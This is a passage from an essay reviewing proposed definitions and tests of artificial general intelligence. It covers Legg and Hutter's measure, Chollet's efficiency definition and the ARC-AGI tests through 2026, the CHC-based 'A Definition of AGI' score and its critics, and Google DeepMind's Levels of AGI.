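Even with an agreed machine, nobody can calculate the score exactly. Finding K requires ruling out every shorter program, and there is no general way to tell whether a program that is still running will ever stop. The score can only be approximated, and Legg and Hutter defend using such an ideal by comparing it to randomness. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any significant regularity, though any actual test can look for only some regularities. If they defined randomness as passing a fixed list of tests, somebody could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Popular AI benchmarks carry a similar risk, because developers can tailor their systems to them.

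Legg and Hutter proposed generating programs at random, testing the agent in the environments those programs describe, and weighting the results by the length of each program. They suggested replacing K with measures that also count a program's running time, so that a computer can calculate them. José Hernández-Orallo had already used such a measure for his C-Test, which consists of letter sequences like those in ordinary intelligence tests, each with a calculated complexity. The sequence a, d, g, j (next letter m) has a complexity of 9, and c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d (next letter d) has a complexity of 14. Legg and Hutter report that the test gave "intuitively reasonable results" when humans took it, but object that test takers only predict and never act.

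Legg and Veness set out to build a practical test from the full measure, a task they describe as "not straightforward". Any such test has to describe its environments in some programming language, and choosing that language amounts to choosing a reference machine.

### Chollet's objection to measuring skill

Legg and Hutter deliberately left computing requirements out of their definition. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain is smaller. They would count even an absurdly large table of ready-made answers as intelligent if it performed well. As a side effect, their measure favours agents that learn from little data, because slow learners miss rewards while they are learning.

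Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, defines a system's intelligence in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) as "a measure of its skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", taking into account priors, experience and generalization difficulty. Priors are what the system has before it starts, including anything its designers built in. Experience is the data or practice it gets. Generalization difficulty is, roughly, how far the tasks differ from what its priors and experience have prepared it for. If two people become equally good at a new card game, one after ten hands and the other after ten thousand, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition, unless that player was given a list of winning moves.

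This is also why he rejects task performance as a measure. With unlimited priors or experience, developers can make a system highly skilled at almost any task even if it barely generalizes. Deep Blue played chess very well, but its designers had to supply that skill, and it applied only to chess. A benchmark score alone doesn't show how much came from the system's ability to learn and how much from its preparation.

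The objection is good, but its force depends on what the definition is for. An employer who wants the accounts done, or a government worried about unemployment, mostly cares what a machine can do, not how it learned to do it. A machine that had learned every job slowly, from enormous amounts of data, would transform the economy while scoring badly on Chollet's measure. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about Chollet's paper, one speaker likes the definition but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion of intelligence" reduces to efficiency in acquiring skill. The speaker still finds it hard to deny that such efficiency is a manifestation of intelligence, which seems about right.

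If priors affect the score, a fair comparison of humans and machines needs tasks that rely on the same priors for both. Chollet took his list from "core knowledge", a theory in developmental psychology that owes much to Elizabeth Spelke. It holds that humans begin life with expectations about objects (they persist when out of sight and don't pass through each other), agents that pursue goals, number, and basic geometry. Much of the evidence comes from measuring how long babies look at things. Infants a few months old tend to stare longer when a toy seems to pass through a solid wall than when the wall stops it, which suggests they expected it to stop. These experiments are decent evidence that the expectations appear early. They are weaker evidence that the expectations are innate, since the infants have already had months of experience, and they can't show that the list is complete. But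 Chollet's tests need only a short list of things that practically every human test-taker knows and that a programmer can also give to a machine.

Chollet also gave a formula. It is based on the same branch of mathematics as Legg and Hutter's K, so it presumably has the same reference machine problem. But his definition has been influential through a series of tests rather than the formula.

### The ARC-AGI tests, 2019 to 2026

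Chollet published the first test, now called ARC-AGI-1, with his definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In an easy puzzle, the rule might be to fill every closed outline with yellow. The puzzles require no language and no facts about the world, and the organizers keep some of them secret so that nobody can train on them. Aguilera Briones notes that the tests are supposed to be easy for humans and to resist memorization and brute force.

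ARC-AGI-1 remained unbeaten for five years. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model trained to reason at length before answering, achieved what ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, called a "breakthrough high score". Running o3 cost about $4,500 a puzzle. A year later, a newer OpenAI model cost only about $12 a puzzle.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with harder puzzles in the same format. That year's competition drew 1,455 teams, and the best entry solved 24% of the puzzles at 20 cents each, according to ARC Prize. The foundation's technical report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), calls the "refinement loop" the year's main advance. In this loop, a system proposes a solution, gets feedback on it and tries again. In December 2025 the startup Poetiq used such a loop, built around OpenAI's GPT-5.2, to reach 75% on the public puzzles for under $8 each. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's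 fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* put that score well above human level. By December 2026 four teams in the competition had passed 85% on the secret puzzles, and the winner scored 91.25%, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*.

These scores only partly measure intelligence in Chollet's sense. On his definition, a system deserves less credit the more experience it needed, and the 2025 winners used hundreds of thousands of synthetic puzzles to reach 24%, practice that people don't need. *ARC Prize 2025* found that leading models' reasoning was still limited by what their knowledge covered, and that this led to new kinds of benchmark contamination, in which test-like material gets into training. The designers can control which priors a puzzle requires and keep the puzzle secret, but they don't lower a score to account for earlier training. Aguilera Briones also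 worries that tests built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for that class rather than general intelligence.

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, was partly an answer to this. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* describes the first two versions as tests of "passive fluid intelligence", while the third puts an agent into an unfamiliar turn-based game without instructions. The agent has to explore, build a model of how the game works, work out the goal, and plan and carry out its moves. About 500 members of the public, chosen without regard to skill at puzzles, played first. Humans can solve every game, and ARC Prize set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. The score therefore depends on both whether an agent succeeds and how many actions it needs. The Decoder reported at the launch that every leading model scored below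 1%.

### Two scores for one model

That lasted only a few months, partly because of the harness, the software that shows a model the state of the game, stores its notes and passes on its moves.

| System (2026) | Standard harness | With provider's adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 (spring) | 0.18% | |
| GPT-5.5 (spring) | 0.43% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July) | 7.8% | |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
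| Gemini 4 Argon (December) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (December) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (December) | 81.2% | |

The spring scores come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the July score from The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, and the December scores from Faisal. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported the 100% score in November.

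OpenAI found the July result puzzling because the same model had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, and had beaten the game Pokémon FireRed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score tripled once the model could keep its earlier reasoning between moves and use "compaction", which condenses a long history to make room. OpenAI had a stake in the result and proposed different test conditions after seeing a bad score, which is reason for suspicion. But a test of general learning may well have a problem if a model does terribly on it while solving research problems in mathematics.

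Five weeks later, on the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for both set-ups. With the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes down, Astra scored 62.7% for about $26,000. With an adapter that also preserves its hidden reasoning state and uses compaction, it scored 99.9% for about $19,000. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, quoted the 99.9% score.

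ARC Prize also varied how much reasoning the model could do. On the standard harness, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. With the adapter, it never fell below 96.7%, even at the setting labelled "none". Most of the missing 37 points therefore seem to come from what Astra lost between moves rather than an inability to work out the games.

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the 99.9% to the software around the model. But the 500 human players also remembered their thinking from one move to the next and weren't made to rely on notes, so the adapter looks like the fairer condition for comparing models with humans. ARC Prize also has a sound reason for keeping the standard harness, since it gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and it thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. Chollet's definition doesn't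 settle which condition to use, because it concerns a "system", which could be the bare model or the model together with its memory. The choice also affects rankings, much as the choice of reference machine does in Legg and Hutter's definition. Claude Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra by eleven points on the standard harness, but Astra scores 100% with an adapter, which other models could at best tie.

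The Astra results also refuted a prediction. Before the launch of ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize had expected the number of actions to keep distinguishing humans from AI, because even a system that solved a game would probably need much more exploration than a person. With the adapter, Astra at its highest reasoning setting used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about 52% fewer on average. The baseline is fairly demanding, since it leaves out people who gave up on a level. ARC Prize reported the failed prediction itself. The failure doesn't refute the definition, but the researchers had used the definition to make a claim about AI that turned out to be false. OpenAI's "most economically valuable work" was never tested in this way.

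Efficiency in actions is only one kind of efficiency, however. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, "as efficiently as a human can". It paid its human players about $12.78 per game attempted, before bonuses, and estimates that the energy a player's brain used on a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. Astra is almost certainly far less energy-efficient than a person. It is also far less efficient in its use of experience, because it trained on vastly more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Chollet's definition includes experience before the test, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only experience gained inside the game.

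### Normal science or a moving target?

ARC Prize did not declare that Astra was AGI. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that saturating the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI", and it repeated this when Astra saturated it. The test's games are small and deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of the world. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, largely agreed with ARC Prize. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) called the result impressive but no proof of AGI "despite the name of the task", and expected many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world.

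A sceptic could find this too convenient. AI systems have now beaten three versions of a test with "AGI" in its name, and each time the foundation has released another version or started work on one. No score on any of them would have counted as success. The foundation also has some interest in there being a gap between humans and machines, since it builds tests for that gap.

The timing mostly favours the foundation. ARC-AGI-2 came out three months after o3's breakthrough on the first version. But ARC Prize had released a preview of ARC-AGI-3 by August 2025, months before Poetiq's 75%, and that year's competition on ARC-AGI-2 ended with the grand prize unclaimed, according to ARC Prize. The third version was therefore not a reaction to a system passing the second. Replacing an instrument that has reached the end of its range is also ordinary practice. Mercury freezes at about −39 °C, so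 a polar scientist can switch to an alcohol thermometer for lower temperatures without redefining cold.

The polar scientist, though, can compare the two thermometers at temperatures where both work. The equivalent evidence for the ARC tests is mixed. The same two teams took the top two places in the 2026 competitions on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3, in opposite order, which suggests some overlap in what the tests measure. But leading models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 when they had nearly saturated ARC-AGI-2. Exploration and memory between moves clearly matter in ARC-AGI-3's interactive games as they did not in ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles. ARC Prize can reasonably say that general intelligence should include both, but then it has broadened the test, and a score on the new version is not simply a more accurate measurement of what the old one tested.

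The series is defensible because each test is an attempt to refute a claim. ARC Prize looks for the "residual gap", meaning tasks that people can learn and AI cannot. One such task is enough to refute the claim that a system can learn whatever humans can, as efficiently as they do. On this view, no score counts as proof, because somebody may still find another such task after a system passes the test. The series ends when people who search hard for these tasks stop finding any, though somebody has to decide how long a search is long enough.

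The rule only works if ordinary people can do the tasks. Faisal reports that ARC-AGI-4, planned for early 2027, will target the "invention gap" with tasks that require genuinely new ideas. In September, ARC Prize was also considering how to evaluate recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Most people have never come up with a genuinely new idea or improved an AI system. If 500 members of the public can solve the new tasks, a machine's failure will reveal the same kind of gap as before. But if only a few gifted inventors can solve them, ARC Prize will have changed the standard from ordinary to exceptional people, and a machine could fail the test even if it can learn everything that most people can.

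## The 2025 definition based on a theory of human abilities

ARC Prize's puzzles and games test how well a system learns something unfamiliar. In October 2025, Hendrycks, Song and 31 colleagues tried to cover the rest of human thinking as well. Their paper, *A Definition of AGI*, defines AGI as AI whose "cognitive versatility and proficiency" match or exceed those of a well-educated adult. It describes tests for ten areas of ability, each worth 10% of an "AGI Score". A system that scores 100% counts as AGI. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%.

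The lead author, Dan Hendrycks, works at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. His co-authors include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, Gary Marcus, and Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who did much to develop the theory behind the list. None of them lists OpenAI as an affiliation, so the company is not grading its own models here. They also leave money out of the definition, pointing out that the iPhone can generate billions of dollars without being generally intelligent. They use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for systems that would make human labour obsolete.

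### How psychologists arrived at the abilities

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory sorts human abilities into three levels. The bottom level contains some 70 narrow abilities, such as associative memory, which people use to link a name to a face. Related narrow abilities form broad ones, such as visual processing, and the top level is a single general factor, g. Raymond Cattell began by distinguishing reasoning about new problems from using what one has learned. His student John Horn added more broad abilities. John Carroll re-analysed more than 460 sets of test results and published his own hierarchy in 1993, and McGrew later proposed merging it with Cattell and Horn's scheme.

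The evidence consists of correlations. People with large vocabularies tend to know more facts, and people who can rotate shapes in their heads tend to be good at imagining how a sheet of paper folds. The link between vocabulary and rotation is weaker, though still positive. Factor analysis of many such results groups vocabulary with factual knowledge under one broad ability, and rotation with folding under another.

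Hendrycks and colleagues call CHC "the most empirically validated model of human intelligence". They add that almost all major tests that clinicians give one-on-one now follow its design. This adoption is better evidence of the theory's influence than of its truth. A publisher who writes five spatial tests because the theory includes a spatial ability will probably find a spatial factor in the results.

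The paper also refers readers to critics within psychology, including Gary Canivez and Eric Youngstrom, who published *Challenges to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll Theory* in 2019, but it doesn't answer their criticisms. One long-running dispute is about g. Carroll thought the evidence for g was strong and Horn rejected it, so CHC combines two theories that differ on whether g belongs at the top. Another is about the broad abilities. Independent psychologists who re-analysed data from commercial tests have often found fewer separate factors than the publishers did, with g accounting for most of what the tests measure reliably.

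If these critics are right, ten separate scores reveal less about a person than they seem to. A defender could answer that a checklist doesn't need a correct theory of how abilities are structured, because a machine that can't remember what happened yesterday lacks something important whether or not memory is a separate factor. This seems a sound defence of the list, but a defender who relies on it can no longer claim that factor analysis determines how many items the list should have, and the total score depends on that number.

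Factor analysis also misses any ability that all healthy adults share to the same degree, because it works on differences between people. Nearly every adult knows that a cup is still there when a book hides it, so a study of adults would find no factor for knowing this. The problem matters more for machines than for people, because a machine might lack such an ability. Hendrycks and colleagues partly make up for it with questions about everyday physics, such as what happens if someone drops a glass bottle on concrete, but they had to use their own judgment to decide which shared abilities to add.

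### The ten domains and the grading

| Domain | Related CHC abilities | Example of a task or pass mark | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Comprehension-knowledge; domain-specific knowledge | Top score on American high-school exams in two sciences | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Reading and writing | Find the typos in a document of several pages | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Quantitative knowledge | Over 95% on a set of geometry problems | 4 | 10 |
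| On-the-spot reasoning | Fluid reasoning | 90th percentile of people on pattern puzzles | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Working memory capacity | Answer questions about a film up to three hours long | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Long-term storage | Repeat a limerick after 48 hours' worth of other experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Retrieval fluency | Make up fewer than 5% of answers to short factual questions | 4 | 4 |
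| Visual processing | Visual processing | Generate a short video of a bear catching a fish | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Auditory processing | Transcribe noisy speech as accurately as people do | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Processing speed; reaction and decision speed | Draw circles with a mouse as fast as an average well-educated adult | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | | 27 | 57 |

Research on people supports the second column of the table, and the authors chose much of the rest. They folded two kinds of knowledge into one domain and at least two kinds of speed into another. They kept memory storage and retrieval apart, although CHC theorists had themselves counted these as one broad ability until 2018. They left out touch and bodily movement on purpose. For some tests, including planning, the naturalness of a synthesized voice, and working out what somebody else believes, they name no CHC ability at all.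 (Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also started from psychology and came up with a different list of ten.)

The equal weights don't come from CHC research either. People's scores on tests of on-the-spot reasoning strongly predict their scores on other cognitive tests, which would be a reason to give reasoning more weight. Hendrycks and colleagues decline to do this because the correlation may not hold for AI systems, and they describe the 10% weights as agnosticism about which abilities matter most. This is candid and probably wise, but it means that they use correlations among humans to choose the domains and then disregard those correlations when they add up the scores.

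Anyone can grade a system using the paper's task descriptions and examples, along with the best tests available at the time. For memory storage, a grader might introduce a system to several fictional people, give it 48 hours' worth of other material, then open a new session and ask which one was the botanist. GPT-5 scored zero in this domain.

Some of the scoring rules are exact. On Raven's matrices, where the test-taker works out the missing piece of a pattern, a system gets no marks for scoring below the human median, one mark from the median up to the 90th percentile, and two marks from there up. The test is given once in words and once in pictures, with two sets of puzzles kept private so that nobody can train on them. Other rules depend much more on the grader's judgment. One gives two marks if a voice sounds "natural and not robotic".

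Grading by hand makes it harder for a company to tune a model to the test, but two graders may disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people could publish different scores, and they leave readers to decide whose judgment is reasonable. They report no trial in which several people independently graded the same model, so it's hard to know whether a five-point gap between two models reflects a difference in ability or just in grading.

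The published total for GPT-5 has changed by one point. An early version of the paper gave 58%, including five points for working memory, although the working memory components in that version add up to four. Hendrycks and colleagues give 57% on the project's website, which matches the components, so the change seems to correct an addition error. Readers also complained online that an early version cited papers that don't exist. Bad references would be a reason to check the paper's sources, but the scores don't depend on them.

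### How much the total depends on the list

Hendrycks and colleagues concede that their weighting is only one of many possible. Readers can use the published scores to calculate overall scores under some of the other weightings.

| Way of combining the scores | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal domains, as published | 27% | 57% |
| Memory storage and retrieval as one domain | 28% | 61% |
| Knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics as one domain | 19% | 47% |
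| No speed domain | 27% | 60% |
| Geometric mean of the ten domains | 0% | 0% |

In the second row, storage (0) and retrieval (4) become one domain scored at their average, 2, which gives roughly the list of domains that CHC theory would have given before 2018. GPT-5 then has 55 marks out of 90. In the third row, the three most school-like domains count as one, on the view that they all reflect what a model has absorbed from text, and GPT-5 has about 37.7 marks out of 80. The geometric mean is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so a single zero makes the whole result zero.

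GPT-5 is the same in every row, so whether it is more or less than halfway to AGI depends on how someone divides up the abilities. "A Definition of AGI" says the scores "concretely quantify" both rapid progress and the remaining gap, but the size of the gap depends partly on the list of abilities.

Two results are the same under any positive weights. The first is that GPT-4 can't come out ahead of GPT-5 in a weighted average, because GPT-5 scores at least as high in every domain. By contrast, the ranking of Rememberer and Planner under Legg and Hutter's formula reversed when the reference machine changed. The second is the verdict on whether a system is AGI, because a system scores 100% when, and only when, it has full marks in every domain. Criticism of the 10% weights therefore applies to scores below 100% but not to the verdict, which depends on which tasks are on the list and where the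 pass marks are.

### A score that penalizes weak spots

Adding up scores lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that a system could look general while failing completely at memory or reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They compare the mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, and they warn that a system scoring 90% overall but 0% on memory storage would have a form of amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the whole cognitive profile along with the total score.

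Fourati instead changes the way of averaging. The formula is:

AGI_p = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to s₁₀ are the domain scores, and p sets how much a high score can make up for a low one. When p is 1, this is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which is stricter. For two domains with scores of 90 and 10, these means are 50, 30 and 18. Fourati's final measure averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1, using the early profile that added up to 58%.

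| Value of p | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average) | 27% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| 0 (geometric mean) | 0% | 16% |
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0% | 0% |
| Final measure | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5's true geometric mean is zero, because it scores zero on memory storage. Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with a tiny positive number, which gives the 16%. The result depends on the number chosen. If Fourati had used 1% as the smallest possible score, GPT-5's geometric mean would have been about 39%.

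The stricter measure is also very sensitive to one domain. Fourati imagines a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% on memory storage and is otherwise the same. Its ordinary average would rise from 58% to 61%, and its geometric mean from 16% to about 55%. Such a large increase might be right if memory holds back everything else. But many of the marks are all-or-nothing. A model that makes up 6% of its answers gets the same zero for hallucinations as one that makes up 90%, and Fourati's method, when applied within a domain, treats both as a total lack of the ability.

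Fourati supports this by noting that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores on ARC-AGI-2, which were 10% and 18% depending on the version. This is weak evidence, because percentages on different tests have no common scale. ARC-AGI-2 scores rose to 75% within months as developers built new systems, which doesn't show that general intelligence quadrupled.

A human case also suggests that the measure is too harsh. Henry Molaison, who lost the ability to form lasting memories of new events after brain surgery in 1953, still scored above average on intelligence tests. His memory loss meant that he needed care for the rest of his life, but few people would conclude that he had almost no general intelligence, though a harmonic mean with a zero in it would imply that.

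Researchers could choose p by experiment rather than taste. They could give a few dozen systems with different ability profiles long pieces of real work and see which value of p best predicts their performance. If systems with poor memory failed however good they were at mathematics, that would justify a low p. Neither Fourati nor Hendrycks and colleagues report such a test.

### Whether a well-educated adult would pass

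The definition compares AI with a well-educated adult, but Hendrycks and colleagues report no scores from well-educated adults on the full set of tests. For some parts, they use human results from earlier research, such as the 86% pass mark on a test of logical deduction and the error rates for transcribing speech. These figures come from different studies with different participants, so they don't show how many of the tests any one person could pass.

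Under the paper's rules, most people would probably not get full marks. The speed domain has ten parts, and a system earns one mark for each part in which it is at least as fast as the average well-educated adult. If scores are spread evenly around the average, about half of those adults would fail any one part. If the ten parts were unrelated, only about one adult in 1,000 would pass them all. People who are quick at one task tend to be quick at others, so the real share is probably larger, but it can't be more than half. Full marks on Raven's matrices require a score at the 90th percentile, which by definition nine out of ten people in the comparison group don't reach.

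Other tasks are even harder, such as remembering a set of 10 to 20 words with at least 90% accuracy after two days' worth of other experience, or generating a realistic short video, which no unaided human can do. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that an AI generates images by direct computation while a person often needs tools, but they include image generation because they think it reflects imagination. They also concede that a score of 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered everything on the list, not someone with a college degree.

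A high bar guards against declaring AGI too early, but it makes the gap between machines and people hard to judge. If a typical graduate scored 75%, for example, GPT-5 would be 18 points behind the people in the definition, instead of the 43 points that its score seems to show. Testing well-educated adults, as ARC Prize did with members of the public, would show whether the tests match the definition they are supposed to make precise.

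### Whether the tests measure the same thing in a machine

Hanna and Bender (2025) raise a more basic problem on their podcast. Psychologists developed these tests to measure people, and anyone who applies them to something else has to show that they are also valid for that purpose. Hendrycks and colleagues offer no evidence that their tests have this property, which is called measurement invariance.

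A test of working memory may not measure the same ability in a language model as in a person. A psychologist reads out a list of words and asks a person to repeat it. The person can no longer hear the words when answering, so the score reflects how much they can hold in mind. When a language model gets the same list as text, the text stays in its input while it answers, so it is more like a person reading the list from a card. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got full marks for this part.

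Hendrycks and colleagues treat the model's input, its "context window", as its working memory. The analogy is reasonable, but psychologists care about working memory partly because it is related to reasoning in people, and a model with ten times the context window may not reason any better.

The published marks give some evidence that the tests work differently for machines than for people. GPT-4 got full marks for writing essays but none for tasks such as counting the letters in a word. A person who can write a good essay can almost always count the r's in "raspberry", but GPT-4 has trouble because it processes text in chunks that are often longer than a letter. Defenders could fairly say that the framework is meant to expose such uneven abilities, and its profile of scores does this well. But a total of 27% needn't mean the same for a machine as for a person. A proper check would give the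 same questions to many people and many AI systems, then compare which questions each group finds hard and which ones the same test-takers tend to get right.

A system may not use external tools in the tests of memory storage, arithmetic or made-up facts, but it may search the web for current affairs. Hendrycks and colleagues call long inputs and web searches "capability contortions", meaning workarounds that hide a missing ability. They think a system that has to look up everything it learned yesterday differs from one that remembers it, and they doubt that this workaround will scale to weeks of accumulated experience.

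This last claim can be tested, and it would justify the ban on tools if true. But people also rely on notes, calendars and libraries, and employers rarely object. Allowing tools could raise GPT-5's total from 57% to as much as 71%, if it then got every mark for memory storage and for avoiding made-up facts. As with Astra's adapter on ARC-AGI-3, the score depends on what counts as part of the system.

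"A Definition of AGI" allows a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. The paper tests GPT-5 in "Auto" mode, which can include such reasoning, and penalizes long thinking only in the speed tests. A person who wrote out each step of a sum on paper would not be doing mental arithmetic. Allowing written reasoning but not external tools can be defended, because the model produces its own reasoning while a search engine supplies facts from outside. This defence is less convincing for a notebook that contains only what the model wrote down.

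Hanna and Bender find speed the hardest domain to justify. They imagine a machine made of rocks and tides that could do everything an AGI should do, but over geological time, and ask why it would not count. CHC theory includes speed because people differ in it and the differences correlate with other abilities. A model's speed depends partly on how many chips a company assigns to it, so adding chips could raise the AGI Score of an unchanged model. Some limit on response time makes practical sense, since an assistant that takes a year to answer can't hold a conversation, but setting one would not require counting speed as a tenth of general intelligence.

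They also criticize the knowledge tests as centred on the United States and Europe. The history section covers European, American, world and art history because American high schools offer advanced exams in those subjects. Study guides for the exams are online, so models have probably trained on them. The paper states that its examples are specific to English and not culturally neutral. The scoring reduces the bias, because a system gets full marks for history if it does well in any two of the four subjects and could skip American history.

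Hanna and Bender's broadest objection is that ranking minds by intelligence is fundamentally a eugenic project, and they cite Cattell's writings on eugenics. Those writings are a good reason to examine closely how people have used intelligence tests, but they don't show that the correlations are wrong. Researchers who reject Cattell's politics can check the correlations themselves.

### A study that reports incompatibility

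In *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation*, Reddy (2025) tried to show directly that CHC doesn't fit language models. Reddy gave models questions on reasoning, knowledge, mathematics, and reading and writing, then scored the answers in two ways. One method gave a mark only if the answer matched the expected text exactly, while the other used an AI model to judge whether the answer contained the right idea. The correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.175 across 1,800 answers, and Reddy concludes that applying human psychometrics to these models is a category error.

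The conclusion doesn't follow. Exact matching is a poor way to grade a chatbot because it marks "The capital of France is Paris" wrong when the expected answer is "Paris". Two scoring methods can disagree for that reason alone, whatever theory of intelligence the questions come from. Marking students' essays by exact match would produce much the same disagreement, which wouldn't show that the students lack abilities.

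On the knowledge tests, every model scored 100% by exact match, yet the judge accepted only 25% to 62% of the same answers. An answer that matches the expected text exactly must contain the right idea, so the most likely explanation is a scoring fault. Reddy's abstract also reports knowledge scores near zero in one sentence and perfect scores in the next. The judge's instructions, as printed, give 1.0 for both correct and incorrect answers. That may be a typing error, but the whole comparison depends on this part of the method.

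Reddy treats the perfect scores as statistically impossible, with odds of about 1 in 10^120 that eight models would each get 50 questions right. This calculation gives each model a 50% chance of getting each question right, as if it were guessing at random. If the chance were 99.9%, all eight would get perfect scores about two times in three.

The IQ scores that Reddy assigns have further problems. The formula needs a human average, but the study describes no human sample. One model gets an IQ of 121 by one method and 81 by another. Four of the eight models in the results get exactly 85, 100 or 115 by both methods, which would be very unlikely if the scale were based on a human population. The list of nine models also includes one model twice.

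A good test of CHC would measure whether the abilities group together in models as they do in people. Reddy didn't analyse this, so the study provides almost no evidence against CHC. It doesn't support Hendrycks and colleagues either, who apply human tests to machines and therefore have to show that the tests still work there.

### What a higher score would mean

When the paper came out, Hendrycks and colleagues thought it unlikely that any system would reach 100% within a year. A later system could have refuted this prediction, but checking it requires somebody to grade the models of 2026 by hand. In August 2026 the project's website still gave scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

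Even critics disagree about what a perfect score would show. *A bad definition of AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the definition "very broken" and too centred on humans, but accepts that anything scoring 100% would have to be as versatile as a person. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives reasons to doubt inferences of this kind. Suppose that a model answers every question about a legal text correctly. This result is consistent with the claim that it can reason about law, but equally consistent with the narrower claim that it can answer questions about a text it has been given. Asking the model for a legal memo that draws on current cases would help distinguish the two claims, whereas asking more questions about supplied texts would not. Reynolds recounts that vendors of legal research tools cited the tools' design when advertising them as free of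 hallucinations, but a later evaluation found hallucinations in more than 17% of queries.

Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their score doesn't directly predict automation, but they do claim that it measures cognitive versatility. A high-scoring system might instead just be good at short, separate tasks of the kind that psychologists write. We couldn't find out which is true by adding more such tasks to the list. A better test would be to give high-scoring and low-scoring systems a job that lasts for weeks, has no counterpart on the list, and draws on several of the ten abilities at once.

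## Google DeepMind's levels and its list of ten faculties

Two years before Hendrycks and colleagues scored GPT-5, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale for AGI but no test to go with it. *Position*, better known as "Levels of AGI" (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), rated AI systems by how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they can handle. Shane Legg co-authored it, as well as a list of ten mental faculties and a procedure for measuring them that Burnell and colleagues at the same laboratory published in March 2026. The procedure gives a system ten scores without adding them up, unlike Legg's 2007 formula, which gives an agent a single number.

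### Six principles and a grid

Morris and colleagues examined nine earlier formulations, including Turing's imitation game and OpenAI's Charter, and drew from them six principles for any definition of AGI:

- Judge what a system can do, not how it does it. A system needs neither consciousness nor humanlike thought.
- Require both generality and performance.
- Require cognitive and metacognitive tasks, such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones.
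- Ask what a system could do, not what people have deployed it to do.
- Use realistic tasks that people value, whether or not anyone pays for them.
- Define stages on the way to AGI, not a single endpoint.

The principle about deployment addresses a weakness in economic definitions. If AGI meant that machines had replaced a certain share of workers, a law against robot surgeons could delay AGI even if the machines' abilities stayed the same. The case for leaving out physical tasks is weaker. Morris and colleagues observe that most definitions leave them out and that robots lag behind other AI, but being hard for machines is an odd reason to drop a task from the definition. They accept that physical skills would make a system more general.

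The principles led to a grid:

| Level | Performance required | Narrow systems | General systems in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the tasks |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
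| 3: Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

"Skilled adults" means people who have the relevant skill, so when the task is writing English, only people fluent in English count. A system qualifies for a level by performing at that level on most cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues think Competent AGI best matches what many earlier authors meant by AGI. They place the definition in OpenAI's Charter at Exceptional, although the Charter doesn't specify a percentile.

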